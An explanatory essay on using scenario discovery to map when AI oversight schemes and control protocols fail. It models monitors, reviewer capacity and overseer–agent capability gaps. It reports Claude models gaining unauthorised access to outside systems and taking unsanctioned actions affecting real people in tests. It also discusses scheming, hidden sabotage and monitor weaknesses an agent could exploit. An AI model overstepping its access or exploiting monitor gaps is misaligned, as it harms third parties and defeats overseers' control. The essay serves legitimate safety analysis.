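# Using scenario discovery to map the conditions under which AI oversight schemes fail

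## What scenario discovery is and why apply it to AI oversight

Scenario discovery is a method for finding the conditions under which a plan fails. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed it for decisions such as how a region should secure its water supply over several decades. An analyst builds a computer model of the plan, runs it hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions, and marks the runs in which the plan misses its goal. The analyst then searches for a short rule that separates those runs from the rest.

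Scenario discovery also suits plans for overseeing AI systems. Developers now give these systems more work than anyone has time to check line by line, and experts dispute most of the facts that determine whether oversight will work. Planners in water, energy and coastal protection have used scenario discovery and related methods for years. Applying it to AI oversight is an adaptation, and as of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the whole procedure on an AI oversight scheme.

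### Oversight schemes and control protocols

An oversight scheme is a set of people, AI monitors and rules meant to catch or prevent harmful behaviour by an AI system. For example, a software company might let an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision, work on its products. The agent edits files, installs packages and runs commands. A second AI system, the monitor, reads each action and flags any that look harmful, such as an attempt to copy customer passwords to an outside server. Flagged actions go into a queue, and engineers read as many as they have time for. Under the company's rules, an engineer may let a flagged action stand, undo it or stop the agent.

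People in such schemes do more than read a queue. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists among their tasks recognising unsafe states, overwriting wrong outputs, taking over manual control and calling in developers who can change the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, or telling real cues from noise, and considers whether overseers have the right information, notice the cues in it and interpret them correctly. Oversight in the coding example can fail at any of these points. The agent's log may omit a command, a tired engineer may skip a line, or an alert engineer may mistake password theft for a routine backup.

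Companies add AI monitors because having people review every action would be too expensive. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, a cheap monitor can cover vastly more actions than people can, but it will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the system it watches. The paper singles out the danger of rare failures. A small amount of expensive oversight will probably keep a system from doing harm in the average case, but the same system may still cause serious damage in an unusual context.

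A control protocol is an oversight scheme designed to hold even if the overseen system is trying to cause harm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that practitioners now apply control techniques to AI agents as they run, but that nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) based on them. It also finds no literature on how people could maintain their checks once AI systems produce code and run experiments in bulk.

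### Why a single forecast is weak

Deep uncertainty exists when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. A car insurer faces ordinary uncertainty because it has long records of accidents. Someone asking whether an oversight scheme will still work on next year's AI systems has no such record.

Experts disagree first about how dangerous the overseen systems will be. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports no consensus on the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. It cites a negligibly small estimate from Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and an estimate of 10 to 20 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

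Experts also dispute how well oversight works once a company deploys a system. Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its AI was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its overseers. The argument assumed that AI systems inside the company would face oversight at least as strong as that of human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the company asserted this without demonstrating it. The paper argues that productivity incentives favour weaker oversight, that people come to trust AI and scrutinise it less, and that review capacity, the share of all actions that human reviewers have time to examine, is unlikely to keep up with the volume of AI output. AI systems may also help to write the monitors and logging tools later used to oversee AI. These are good reasons to doubt the assumption, but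 they do not provide a better estimate of how strong oversight will be.

The disputed quantities also interact. In an invented example, the coding agent takes 1,000 actions a day, the monitor flags 40, and engineers have time to examine 50. Engineers can examine every flagged action, so a forecast using these figures as best estimates would pass the scheme. But if a new version of the agent writes code in an unfamiliar style, and extra false alarms raise the number of flags to 80, then 30 flagged actions a day go unread. A harmful action may be among them even though the monitor caught it. If the agent's output then doubles and the monitor flags the same share, 110 flagged actions a day go unread.

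*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls the usual procedure "predict-then-act", which means combining the evidence into a best estimate of the future, then choosing the best action for that future. The paper says this works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. When they aren't, it tends to produce gridlock, where people argue over projections instead of solutions, or overconfidence, where people choose plans that fail when the future turns out differently.

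Lempert and colleagues use federal terrorism insurance as their example. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government guaranteed insurers against very large terrorist losses, and in 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the guarantee. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs and found that the two most important were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. At almost any share other than zero, the two agencies would have reached the opposite answer. Lempert and colleagues are describing their own institution's success, and RAND's model also rested on assumptions. Even so, the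 official estimate depended on one guess about how politicians would behave, and readers could not see that from a single forecast.

### Where the method came from

RAND traces its work on the long-range future to the late 1950s and 1960s, when its staff developed scenario analysis and the Delphi method, which polls experts in repeated rounds. A dispute over computer models shaped the later methods. In the early 1980s, RAND was investing heavily in combat simulations. When Argentina landed forces on the Falkland Islands in 1982, a British fleet needed two months to sail there, and sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to use that time to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what that insight was worth.

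In 1993, Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher, distinguished two uses of a model. A consolidative model combines the known facts into one package that, once validated, can stand in for the real system, as an engineer's model of a bridge can. An exploratory model is used to work out the consequences of many different assumptions without favouring any of them. Nobody can validate a model of how people will oversee AI systems that do not exist yet, so any such model has to be exploratory.

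Robust Decision Making (RDM) grew out of this idea. RAND describes it as a framework for identifying robust strategies, characterising their vulnerabilities and weighing the trade-offs among them. A robust strategy performs well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures, even if another strategy would do better in the future that seems most likely. RDM is a cycle of four steps. Decision-makers set out their goals, options and uncertainties; analysts run the model many times; they look for the conditions under which the plan fails; and everyone weighs possible remedies and starts again if necessary. Scenario discovery is the third step, though the name often covers the model runs as well.

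Scenario discovery took its present form in studies of water supply. Planners had long written a few contrasting scenarios by hand, and their choice could look arbitrary or biased. In *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, Groves and Lempert (2007) instead used statistical analysis of many simulation runs to find the scenarios that mattered most to California water managers' decisions. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the open-source modelling package EMA Workbench, credits Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert with introducing scenario discovery in 2010. It reuses their original data, so a newcomer can repeat the analysis on an ordinary computer.

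### Working backward from failure

RAND's work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, is an example of this reversal. The agency had adopted a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. Lempert and colleagues recount that RAND started with the plan and tested it in 200 cases, each with its own assumptions about climate, costs and the agency's ability to carry the plan out. A conventional study would have forecast the climate first and then assessed how the plan would perform. The agency counted a case as a failure if total costs were at least 20 percent above the original best estimate, and 120 cases failed.

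Analysts then looked for what the failures had in common. Three of the six uncertain inputs mattered, but only in combination: precipitation fell by 10 percent or more, the share of it seeping into aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more severely than expected. When any of the three was missing, the plan generally worked. From this, the agency learned what to monitor and what to fix. It kept the plan but added some early investments and a regular check on supply and demand, which cut the failing cases from 120 to 25.

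Applied to an oversight scheme, the work runs in this order:

1. State what the scheme is supposed to achieve, the failure threshold (the level of performance below which it has failed) and the conditions, meaning the uncertain inputs such as review capacity.
2. Build a model that turns one value for every condition into a result.
3. Sample many combinations of values and run the model once on each. One such run is a case.
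4. Label every case a success or a failure.
5. Search for a failure region, a set of ranges on a few conditions within which failures cluster. Analysts commonly use an algorithm called PRIM, and they judge a region by its coverage (the share of all failures that fall inside it) and its density (the share of cases inside it that are failures).
6. Test whether the region is real, change the scheme to shrink it, and run the cases again.

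The result is a conditional statement. For the coding agent, it might be that the scheme fails when the monitor flags more than 6 percent of actions and reviewers can read fewer than 5 percent. People with opposite expectations about AI can both accept such a statement, then use measurements to partly settle whether the company meets those conditions. However, the statement carries no probability. The water plan failed in 60 percent of the cases, but that is a share of the assumptions RAND tried, not a 60 percent chance of failure.

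### How far the method has reached AI

So far, more people have called for using these methods on AI than have used them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers' safety policies assume prevention will succeed, and recommends RDM to test strategies across hundreds of plausible futures. Mengesha runs no model, and the paper's concrete proposal is a public registry of crisis plans. *Rebooting AI Governance*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, sketches how an analyst might simulate governments, companies and users as interacting agents and then search for robust policies, with fairness and existential risk as examples. The essay describes its model outlines as rough and preliminary. A 2026 post on the same forum proposes an open-source model that would generate tens of thousands of futures for AI governance think tanks to test their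 plans against. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance.

Related research uses other tools. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) review how classical risk techniques, such as fault trees and Bayesian networks, could be applied to advanced AI, and find current efforts fragmented. Like scenario discovery, a fault tree works backward from failure, but the analyst has to draw the causes by hand instead of extracting them from simulation runs. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) proposes judging AI decision policies by the spread of outcomes they produce in simulations across uncertain environments. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a policy that decides how much authority to give an AI whose behaviour is degraded, noisy, improving or reliable, and finds that the policy withdraws authority as the evidence worsens. Testing a policy on scenarios picked in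 advance can confirm that it behaves sensibly in those scenarios, but will miss any combination of conditions that nobody thought to include.

*Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, is the closest work to an application of scenario discovery to AI oversight. It models a race between AI misbehaviour and efforts to detect it. The model divides the labour that builds new AI systems into a cooperative and an uncooperative pool. Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative successors by accident, which the modellers call leakage. Monitoring and repair catch some of these successors, while uncooperative systems get better at evading detection. A run counts as high-risk if the uncooperative share rises above 10 percent, a threshold the modellers call somewhat arbitrary. On their central estimates, the share settles at about 25 percent. When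 they draw the uncertain inputs at random, 35 percent of the sampled runs end well.

The modellers also find that, in the central case, halving the leakage, roughly tripling the monitoring, or making repair six times faster would each bring the share under 10 percent. They then test a warning rule that checks whether observed misbehaviour is higher than today's level at the point when AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. Of the sampled worlds where it is no higher, 60 percent end well, compared with 29 percent of those where it is higher.

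This work resembles scenario discovery in that it samples inputs, sets a failure threshold and produces simple rules. But its warning rule relies on a signal that appears partway through a run, whereas scenario discovery defines failure regions by their starting assumptions. The rescues change one input at a time, which can miss failures that depend on a combination, such as the three conditions that had to coincide for the California water plan to fail. An interactive map lets readers explore combinations but does not search them systematically. The model also covers AI development as a whole rather than one company's scheme, and it assumes that cooperative work is never corrected by mistake, which leaves out the false alarms that overwhelmed the reviewers in the coding example.

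An analyst studying an oversight scheme can therefore use established methods for sampling, searching for regions and measuring their quality, but the model of the scheme has to be new. RAND could build its water model on an existing planning platform, while AI oversight has no equivalent. EleutherAI concedes that it has only weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments for several of its most important inputs, including the relative advantage of evasion over monitoring.

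## Stating the oversight claim, the failure threshold and the uncertain conditions

Before building a model of an oversight scheme, an analyst has to decide what goes into it and what should come out. RAND analysts use a frame called XLRM for this, which sorts the parts of a decision problem under four letters:

- **X, exogenous uncertainties:** facts that affect the outcome but that the decision-maker does not control. These are the conditions that vary from case to case.
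- **L, policy levers:** the actions the decision-maker can choose.
- **R, relationships:** the model that connects the choices and the uncertainties to results.
- **M, measures of performance:** the results by which people judge the plan.

In symbols, M = R(X, L). Scenario discovery holds L fixed at the plan under test and varies X.

Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, describes a use of the method in Sacramento, California, where the regional council of governments had adopted a transport plan in 2016. The plan was meant to improve mobility and equity by 2035 while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases. The table compares that problem with the AI coding agent from the previous section.

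| | Sacramento transport plan | Overseen coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| X | Fuel efficiency of cars; how strongly driving responds to its cost and to economic growth | The agent's ability; how often the monitor catches harmful actions; how much work the agent produces |
| L | Targeted transport investments; more compact growth | Choice of monitor; how readily it flags; reviewers' hours; the agent's access to tools and the internet |
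| R | A simple model fitted to the council's own travel model | A model of agent, monitor and reviewers, which the analyst has to build |
| M | Mobility, equity and emissions in 2035 | Share of harmful actions missed; time to detection; harmless work delayed |

It helps to fill in M first, because a factor belongs under X only if it could change a result that somebody cares about.

### Turning a vague claim into one that can fail

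The claim "The monitor keeps risk low" cannot go in the M row. It has no stated harm, period, setting or numerical threshold for "low", so no model run could show it to be false.

AI developers do publish claims like this. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" of the company's AI systems acting on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is better organised. It divides the argument about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims, so a critic can accept one and dispute another. But the claims still rest on phrases such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A commentary on a personal blog, *Anthropic's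 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell from those words whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra sees this as a problem across the industry. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control.

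Developers can fairly reply that a probability of catastrophe would be mostly guesswork, and that printing "0.3 percent" would make the guess look more reliable than it is. Scenario discovery works without that probability because it requires only a threshold on some quantity that the model calculates for each case from that case's assumptions.

For the coding agent, the vague claim might become: "Over 30 days, with the agent taking 1,000 actions a day, the monitor and the engineers together find at least 90 percent of harmful actions within 24 hours." The company would also have to define "harmful", for instance as copying customer data out of the company, weakening a security check or altering the agent's own logs. A case in which the agent takes 20 harmful actions would then pass if the monitor and the engineers find 19 of them in time, missing 5 percent, and fail if they find only 17,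 missing 15 percent.

The new wording also makes clear a problem that was hard to see in the old one. In some cases the agent will take no harmful actions, so the share missed is zero divided by zero. The analyst could count these cases as passes or leave them out, but either choice changes the results. The analyst could instead have the model insert harmful attempts in every case, which suits a control protocol because it is designed to cope with such attempts.

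### Choosing the failure threshold

The share of harmful actions missed is the easiest measure to model because it requires no guess about how often the agent misbehaves. But it counts every miss equally, as if a deleted log entry mattered as much as a stolen customer database.

Expected harm corrects for this by multiplying the share missed by the number of harmful attempts and the average damage of a missed action. The two measures can rank schemes in opposite orders. Suppose one agent attempts 2 harmful actions a month and its overseers miss half of them, so 1 gets through. Another agent attempts 200 and its overseers miss only 5 percent, so 10 get through. The second scheme misses a smaller share but lets through more harmful actions. However, nobody knows well how many attempts there will be or how much damage each would do. A scheme can also pass a threshold for expected harm merely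 because the agent is well behaved or incapable, even if the oversight is poor.

Time to detection matters most when damage builds up or when people can still reverse it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's first search missed one from January 2026, and the company came across the transcripts only in August, while gathering material for outside evaluators. This incident would count as a success for oversight if the threshold were "found within a year", but as a failure if it were "found within 24 hours". Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats separately in its *Risk Report*, and a threshold should do the same. Discovering a password theft a day later does not undo it, so for irreversible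 harms only actions blocked beforehand should count as caught.

An analyst can also combine several thresholds. In the Sacramento study, Lempert counted a case as a success only if the plan met all of its goals. An oversight scheme needs at least one measure of useful work alongside its safety measure, because a monitor that blocked every action would miss no harmful ones. The coding company might require that the scheme miss no more than 10 percent of harmful actions and delay no more than 5 percent of harmless ones. A single combined label mixes cases where harm slipped through with cases where false alarms stopped the work. These failures probably have different causes, so a search for one simple rule covering both may find none. It is safer to record each measure separately and search for each kind of failure on its own as well as for the combination.

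All of these thresholds are absolute. RAND analysts also use relative ones, usually based on regret, which is the gap between a plan's result and the best result any available plan achieves in the same case. If the agent far outclasses every affordable monitor, every scheme may miss more than 10 percent and so fail the absolute threshold, but regret still distinguishes between them. For example, a scheme that misses 30 percent where the best alternative misses 28 has a regret of 2 percentage points. The decision whether to deploy at all should rest on the absolute threshold, because the best available scheme may still be unsafe.

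At present, the developer usually sets the threshold and judges whether its systems have crossed it. Anthropic lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for chemical and biological weapons among the changes since its previous risk report. Revising a threshold can be sensible as knowledge improves, but a pass means little if the developer changed the threshold after the results came in. Even when a threshold stays fixed, people can disagree about whether a system has crossed it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to extensive private data when it examined Anthropic's claims about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

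Scenario discovery makes such disputes easier to handle. The analyst stores the raw result of every case, so anyone can relabel the cases with a different threshold without rerunning the model. Lempert describes a related exercise about an imaginary town on a clean lake, where residents with three worldviews disagree over a development that would bring jobs and pollution. Analysts ran the whole procedure once for each worldview, then looked for policies that performed tolerably under all three. A company could likewise label its cases by its own threshold, by a regulator's and by one its customers would accept. It should publish all three thresholds before the first run. A later section covers how much the results change with the threshold.

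### Separating choices from conditions

A quantity is a lever if the developer can set its value and be sure that the change has taken effect. Otherwise, it is an uncertainty. The number of hours engineers spend on review is a lever, but review capacity is an uncertainty because it is the share of the agent's actions that engineers can examine. That share depends on the volume of work and the reading time per action, both of which depend partly on the agent. For example, if engineers have five hours a day and need six minutes per action, they can examine 50 actions, which is 5 percent of 1,000 but only 2.5 percent of 2,000.

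A developer chooses how suspicious the monitor should be, but not its detection rate (the share of harmful actions it flags) or its false-flag rate (the share of harmless actions it flags). Those rates depend on both that setting and the agent being monitored.

The phrase "and be sure that it had taken effect" matters because safeguards are often weaker in practice than on paper. In the tests that led to the four incidents, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The blog commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also mentions that a gap in one of the company's classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content, went unnoticed for eleven months. In XLRM terms, the decision to cut off the internet or run a classifier is a lever, and whether the safeguard is working on a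 given day is an uncertainty.

An analyst who samples a lever as though it were an uncertainty may find that the scheme fails when the company hires too few reviewers, which is a decision the company could change. Treating an uncertainty as a lever is worse because it hides the failure. Google DeepMind's safety case made a similar error by assuming strong internal oversight.

### Setting the ranges

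Each condition needs a lowest and a highest value. Where experts disagree, the range should include every informed party's view, because a party whose view is left out has good reason to reject the result. Making the range too wide is also a less serious error than making it too narrow, because readers can later discard implausible cases but won't see failures that the range excluded.

Evidence still has to limit the ranges, or absurd cases will crowd out useful ones. An early RAND study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies took its input ranges from published estimates and required its model to reproduce about fifty years of economic history. The resulting 1,611 futures still differed by up to a factor of ten in their mid-century emissions. An analyst of AI oversight has only months of logs to work from, and has to state which limits are assumptions.

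A common measure of capability is the time horizon, the human working time of the longest tasks that an AI system completes about half the time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, puts it at more than two days. In a June progress report, METR (2026) says that agents could recreate some complex programs that would take people weeks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data behind these figures. METR had treated the human time for each task as exactly known, but realistic errors in those times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing two days by 2.3 gives a lower limit of about one day. Reading "weeks" as four weeks and multiplying by 2.3 gives an upper limit of about nine weeks, which the table below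 rounds up to ten. A scheme meant to last beyond current systems needs a higher upper limit.

The table lists the agent's general ability separately from the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between the agent and its overseer. General ability determines how much harm the agent could do, but whether the overseer would notice depends more on the gap. The next section gives formulas for how noticing depends on the gap.

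The same METR assessment gives a detection rate above 80 percent, but in artificial scenarios. Real agents may be better at avoiding detection, particularly if they find a weakness. According to METR's *Updates*, testers spent three weeks attacking internal monitoring systems at Anthropic in early 2026 and three weeks at OpenAI later that year, and found new vulnerabilities at both companies. An agent that knew of such a vulnerability might face a detection rate near zero for actions that exploit it.

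Anthropic's search for further incidents gives a rough guide to the false-flag rate. A first-stage scan flagged 9.2 million of roughly 481 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, and a closer reading by Claude found only the four incidents already known. The scan looked for signs of internet access, not for harm, so the figure indicates only the rough scale of the rate.

The attempt rate, meaning how often an agent tries something harmful, has the widest range of all. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs, or about 1 in 5. The UK AI Security Institute had given the model internet access and a hacking challenge, with its cyber safeguards off. The two figures differ by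 a factor of about 25 million, but they measure different things. In many of the 481 million transcripts, no such action was possible, while the UK test invited aggressive behaviour. The contrast mostly shows that the attempt rate depends on the deployment, which is why the table lists it under deployment.

| Condition | Unit | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | |
| Time horizon | Human working time | 1 day to 10 weeks | METR and METR, widened by the factor from ErnestScribbler |
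| Capability gap | Agent's time horizon divided by the monitor's | 1 to 10 | Lower limit: the same model in both roles. Upper limit: assumption |
| **Monitor reliability** | | | |
| Detection rate | Percent of harmful actions flagged | 10 to 95 | METR for artificial scenarios; the lower limit assumes the agent finds a weakness |
| False-flag rate | Percent of harmless actions flagged | 0.5 to 10 | Scale from Anthropic; width is an assumption |
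| Monitored share | Percent of actions that reach the monitor | 50 to 100 | Known gaps at Anthropic; their size is an assumption |
| **Deployment** | | | |
| Attempt rate | Share of runs with a harmful attempt | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 5 | Anthropic's search and Anthropic's account of the British test |
| Review capacity | Percent of all actions | 0.5 to 10 | Five hours a day, with up to ten times the volume or half the reading time |
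| Reviewer accuracy | Percent of harmful flagged actions that reviewers recognise | 50 to 95 | Assumption |

The human part of the scheme has the least evidence behind it. A company could improve on the last row with fairly little effort by planting known harmful actions in the queue and counting how many the engineers recognise.

### Rewriting METR's judgement as a claim

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report shows what the frame adds. Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for its models as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far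 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

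Anthropic and METR both rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage "low", but for different reasons, which the rating alone doesn't show. Such sabotage requires that a model attempt it, that the model be able to carry it out, and that nobody stop it in time. Alignment training makes the model less likely to try, limited capability makes it less able to succeed, and safeguards help people stop it in time. METR relied mostly on the model's limited capability.

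A testable version of METR's judgement could be: "With the July 2026 safeguards in place, no more than 1 in 100 attempts at serious hidden sabotage succeeds and stays undetected for 30 days, as long as the model can carry out only a small share of such projects." The 1 in 100 and the 30 days are invented for illustration. Because the claim counts failures per attempt, it doesn't depend on alignment training to make attempts rarer, which fits METR's reluctance to rely on that training.

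If a model can carry out 1 in 200 sabotage projects, at most 0.5 percent of attempts succeed, and the case passes even without oversight. If it can carry out half of them and oversight catches 80 percent of those, 10 percent of attempts succeed undetected and the case fails. To pass, oversight would have to catch 98 percent of the sabotage the model could carry out. These calculations assume that ability and detection are independent, which favors the scheme, because a more capable model would probably also hide better.

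In XLRM terms, the levers are fixed at the safeguards Anthropic had in place. These include automated monitoring after the fact, reviews of code changes, classifiers that block actions, and sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed environment. The analyst would sample the share of sabotage projects the model can carry out, along with the capability gap, detection rate, monitored share, review capacity and reviewer accuracy. They would leave out the attempt rate because the claim is stated per attempt, but would need it to measure expected harm.

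The range for capability needs the most care, because METR's agreement depends on how capable the models are, and neither organisation could put a firm bound on this. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the risk report covers, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. The limitations Anthropic lists for its own argument include the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The sample should therefore extend well beyond the level at which METR thought the risk low. If it stopped there, nearly every case would pass whatever the monitors did, and the runs would reproduce METR's conclusion without testing the oversight.

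## Modelling an overseer that is weaker than the system it oversees

To decide whether a case passes, an analyst needs the probability that the monitor catches harm at each capability gap in the sample. Sampling that probability directly would be simpler, but it would produce some cases in which the monitor catches nearly everything even though the agent is far more capable. The results would then not show how large a gap the scheme can tolerate. The sabotage calculation set the probability directly, assuming that oversight catches 80 percent.

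*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contains the fullest published model of this relationship. It treats oversight as a game between two AI systems. One tries to do something it isn't allowed to do, and the other, usually weaker, tries to stop it.

### Elo scores and the chance of winning

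Chess organisations rate players with Elo scores, which rise when a player wins and fall when a player loses. The difference between two players' scores predicts how often each will win. The MIT researchers use the same formula. If the overseer has score E_G and the overseen system has score E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

When the scores are equal, the exponent is zero, 10^0 is 1, and p is one half. Other differences give these values:

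| Overseen system's lead in Elo points | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| −400 | 91% |
| −200 | 76% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The number 400 is a chess convention. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), which puts its results on a similar scale, treats the number as a convenience of presentation. Only the differences between scores affect the odds, so adding 1,000 points to every score would leave the odds unchanged.

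Each AI system gets two scores, one for overseeing and one for being overseen, because a system that is good at hiding things may be mediocre at finding them. The researchers played the systems against each other in pairs and chose the scores that best reproduced the observed win rates.

A single chance of winning doesn't distinguish a monitor's detection rate from its false-flag rate, which the next section covers separately.

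### From general ability to skill at oversight

Nobody can play thousands of games against an AI system that does not exist yet. To say anything about future systems, the model has to link skill at a particular game to general ability, which forecasters can at least extrapolate. The MIT researchers propose a line with a flat stretch at each end:

- Below some level of general ability g₁, a system can't play the game at all, and its score stays at a minimum. A toddler loses every game of chess, and so does a slightly brighter toddler.
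- Between g₁ and g₂, the score rises in a straight line. The slope says how many points of game score each point of general ability is worth.
- Above g₂, the score stays at a maximum, because there is nothing left to learn. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

They call this curve a double ReLU, after the ReLU, a function common in machine learning that is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line. Subtracting one ReLU from another gives the curve its two plateaus.

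Because of the plateaus, an oversight scheme can weaken even when the gap in general ability between monitor and agent stays the same. Suppose the monitor has reached its upper plateau and the agent has not. If the company replaces both with systems 100 points higher in general ability, the monitor's score stays where it was and the agent's rises.

The researchers first tested the curve on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who lands on 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so once a system has found that strategy, more intelligence doesn't help. The researchers had AI systems of varying ability write programs to play the game, then ran the programs against each other. Scores were flat among the weakest systems, rose in the middle and levelled off at the top, though some weak systems strayed from the curve.

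The researchers measured general ability using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems and vote for the better one. They concede that the measure is imperfect, since people may vote for a pleasant answer over an intelligent one.

### Two roles, two slopes

The main experiments used 14 AI systems and ran from February to April 2025. In the party game Mafia, one secret Mafia member tries to eliminate five villagers, who act as the overseers. The villagers discuss their suspicions and vote each day on whom to remove. Performance in both roles improved roughly linearly with general ability, but the villagers' detection improved faster than the Mafia member's deception.

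In debate, two AI debaters argued opposite sides of a question over three rounds. A judge, acting as the overseer, read the transcript and won by choosing the correct side. The experiment used 20 questions from each of four question sets. On three of the sets, judges scored higher as their general ability rose, but debaters' scores hardly changed as theirs did. Presumably a stronger debater argues both the true and the false side better, and the improvements cancel out. On the remaining set, neither role improved much.

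The researchers also ran a wargame and a game about backdoors in code. In the backdoor game, the overseen system's score rose more with general ability than the overseer's did. In the wargame, the overseer's score rose with general ability while the overseen system's stayed nearly constant.

### Nested oversight

If a system is too strong for a trusted overseer to check, a company might work up to it in stages. The trusted system checks one slightly stronger than itself. If that check succeeds, the newly trusted system checks the next one, and so on. The MIT researchers call this nested scalable oversight, and describe it with four parameters:

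- **Δ_general**, the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system
- **Δ_domain**, the gap between their scores in the particular game
- **m_G**, the slope of the overseer's line
- **m_H**, the slope of the overseen system's line

The model divides the general gap into n equal steps. Setting the first overseer's score to zero, the scores at step j, counting from 0 to n − 1, are

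G_j = j × m_G × Δ_general / n

H_j = Δ_domain − m_H × Δ_general + (j + 1) × m_H × Δ_general / n

Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

p_win(n) = p(G_0, H_0) × p(G_1, H_1) × … × p(G_(n−1), H_(n−1))

When both slopes equal 1, the overseen system leads by Δ_domain − Δ_general + Δ_general/n at every step. The table uses a general gap of 400 points and two invented games. In the first game, the overseer would have a 400-point head start against an opponent of equal general ability, so Δ_domain is 0; in the second, it would have no head start, so Δ_domain is 400.

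| Number of steps | Success with a 400-point head start | Success with no head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 76.0% × 76.0% = 57.7% | 24.0% × 24.0% = 5.8% |
| 3 | 82.3% × 82.3% × 82.3% = 55.7% | 31.7% × 31.7% × 31.7% = 3.2% |

Smaller steps are each easier, but more of them are needed. When the game favours the overseer, two steps work better than one. In an even game, each additional step makes oversight worse, and the researchers prove that a single step is best whenever the two gaps are equal and both slopes are 1. Nesting also doesn't help if the overseen system's line is flat, because the first overseer then faces an equally difficult opponent however small the step.

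The researchers then applied the formula to their four games, choosing the best number of steps for each. These are the success rates at a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's rate of 51.7 percent is far higher than the others, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random almost never wins, so the 13.5 percent rate in Mafia may reflect more skill than the rate in debate.

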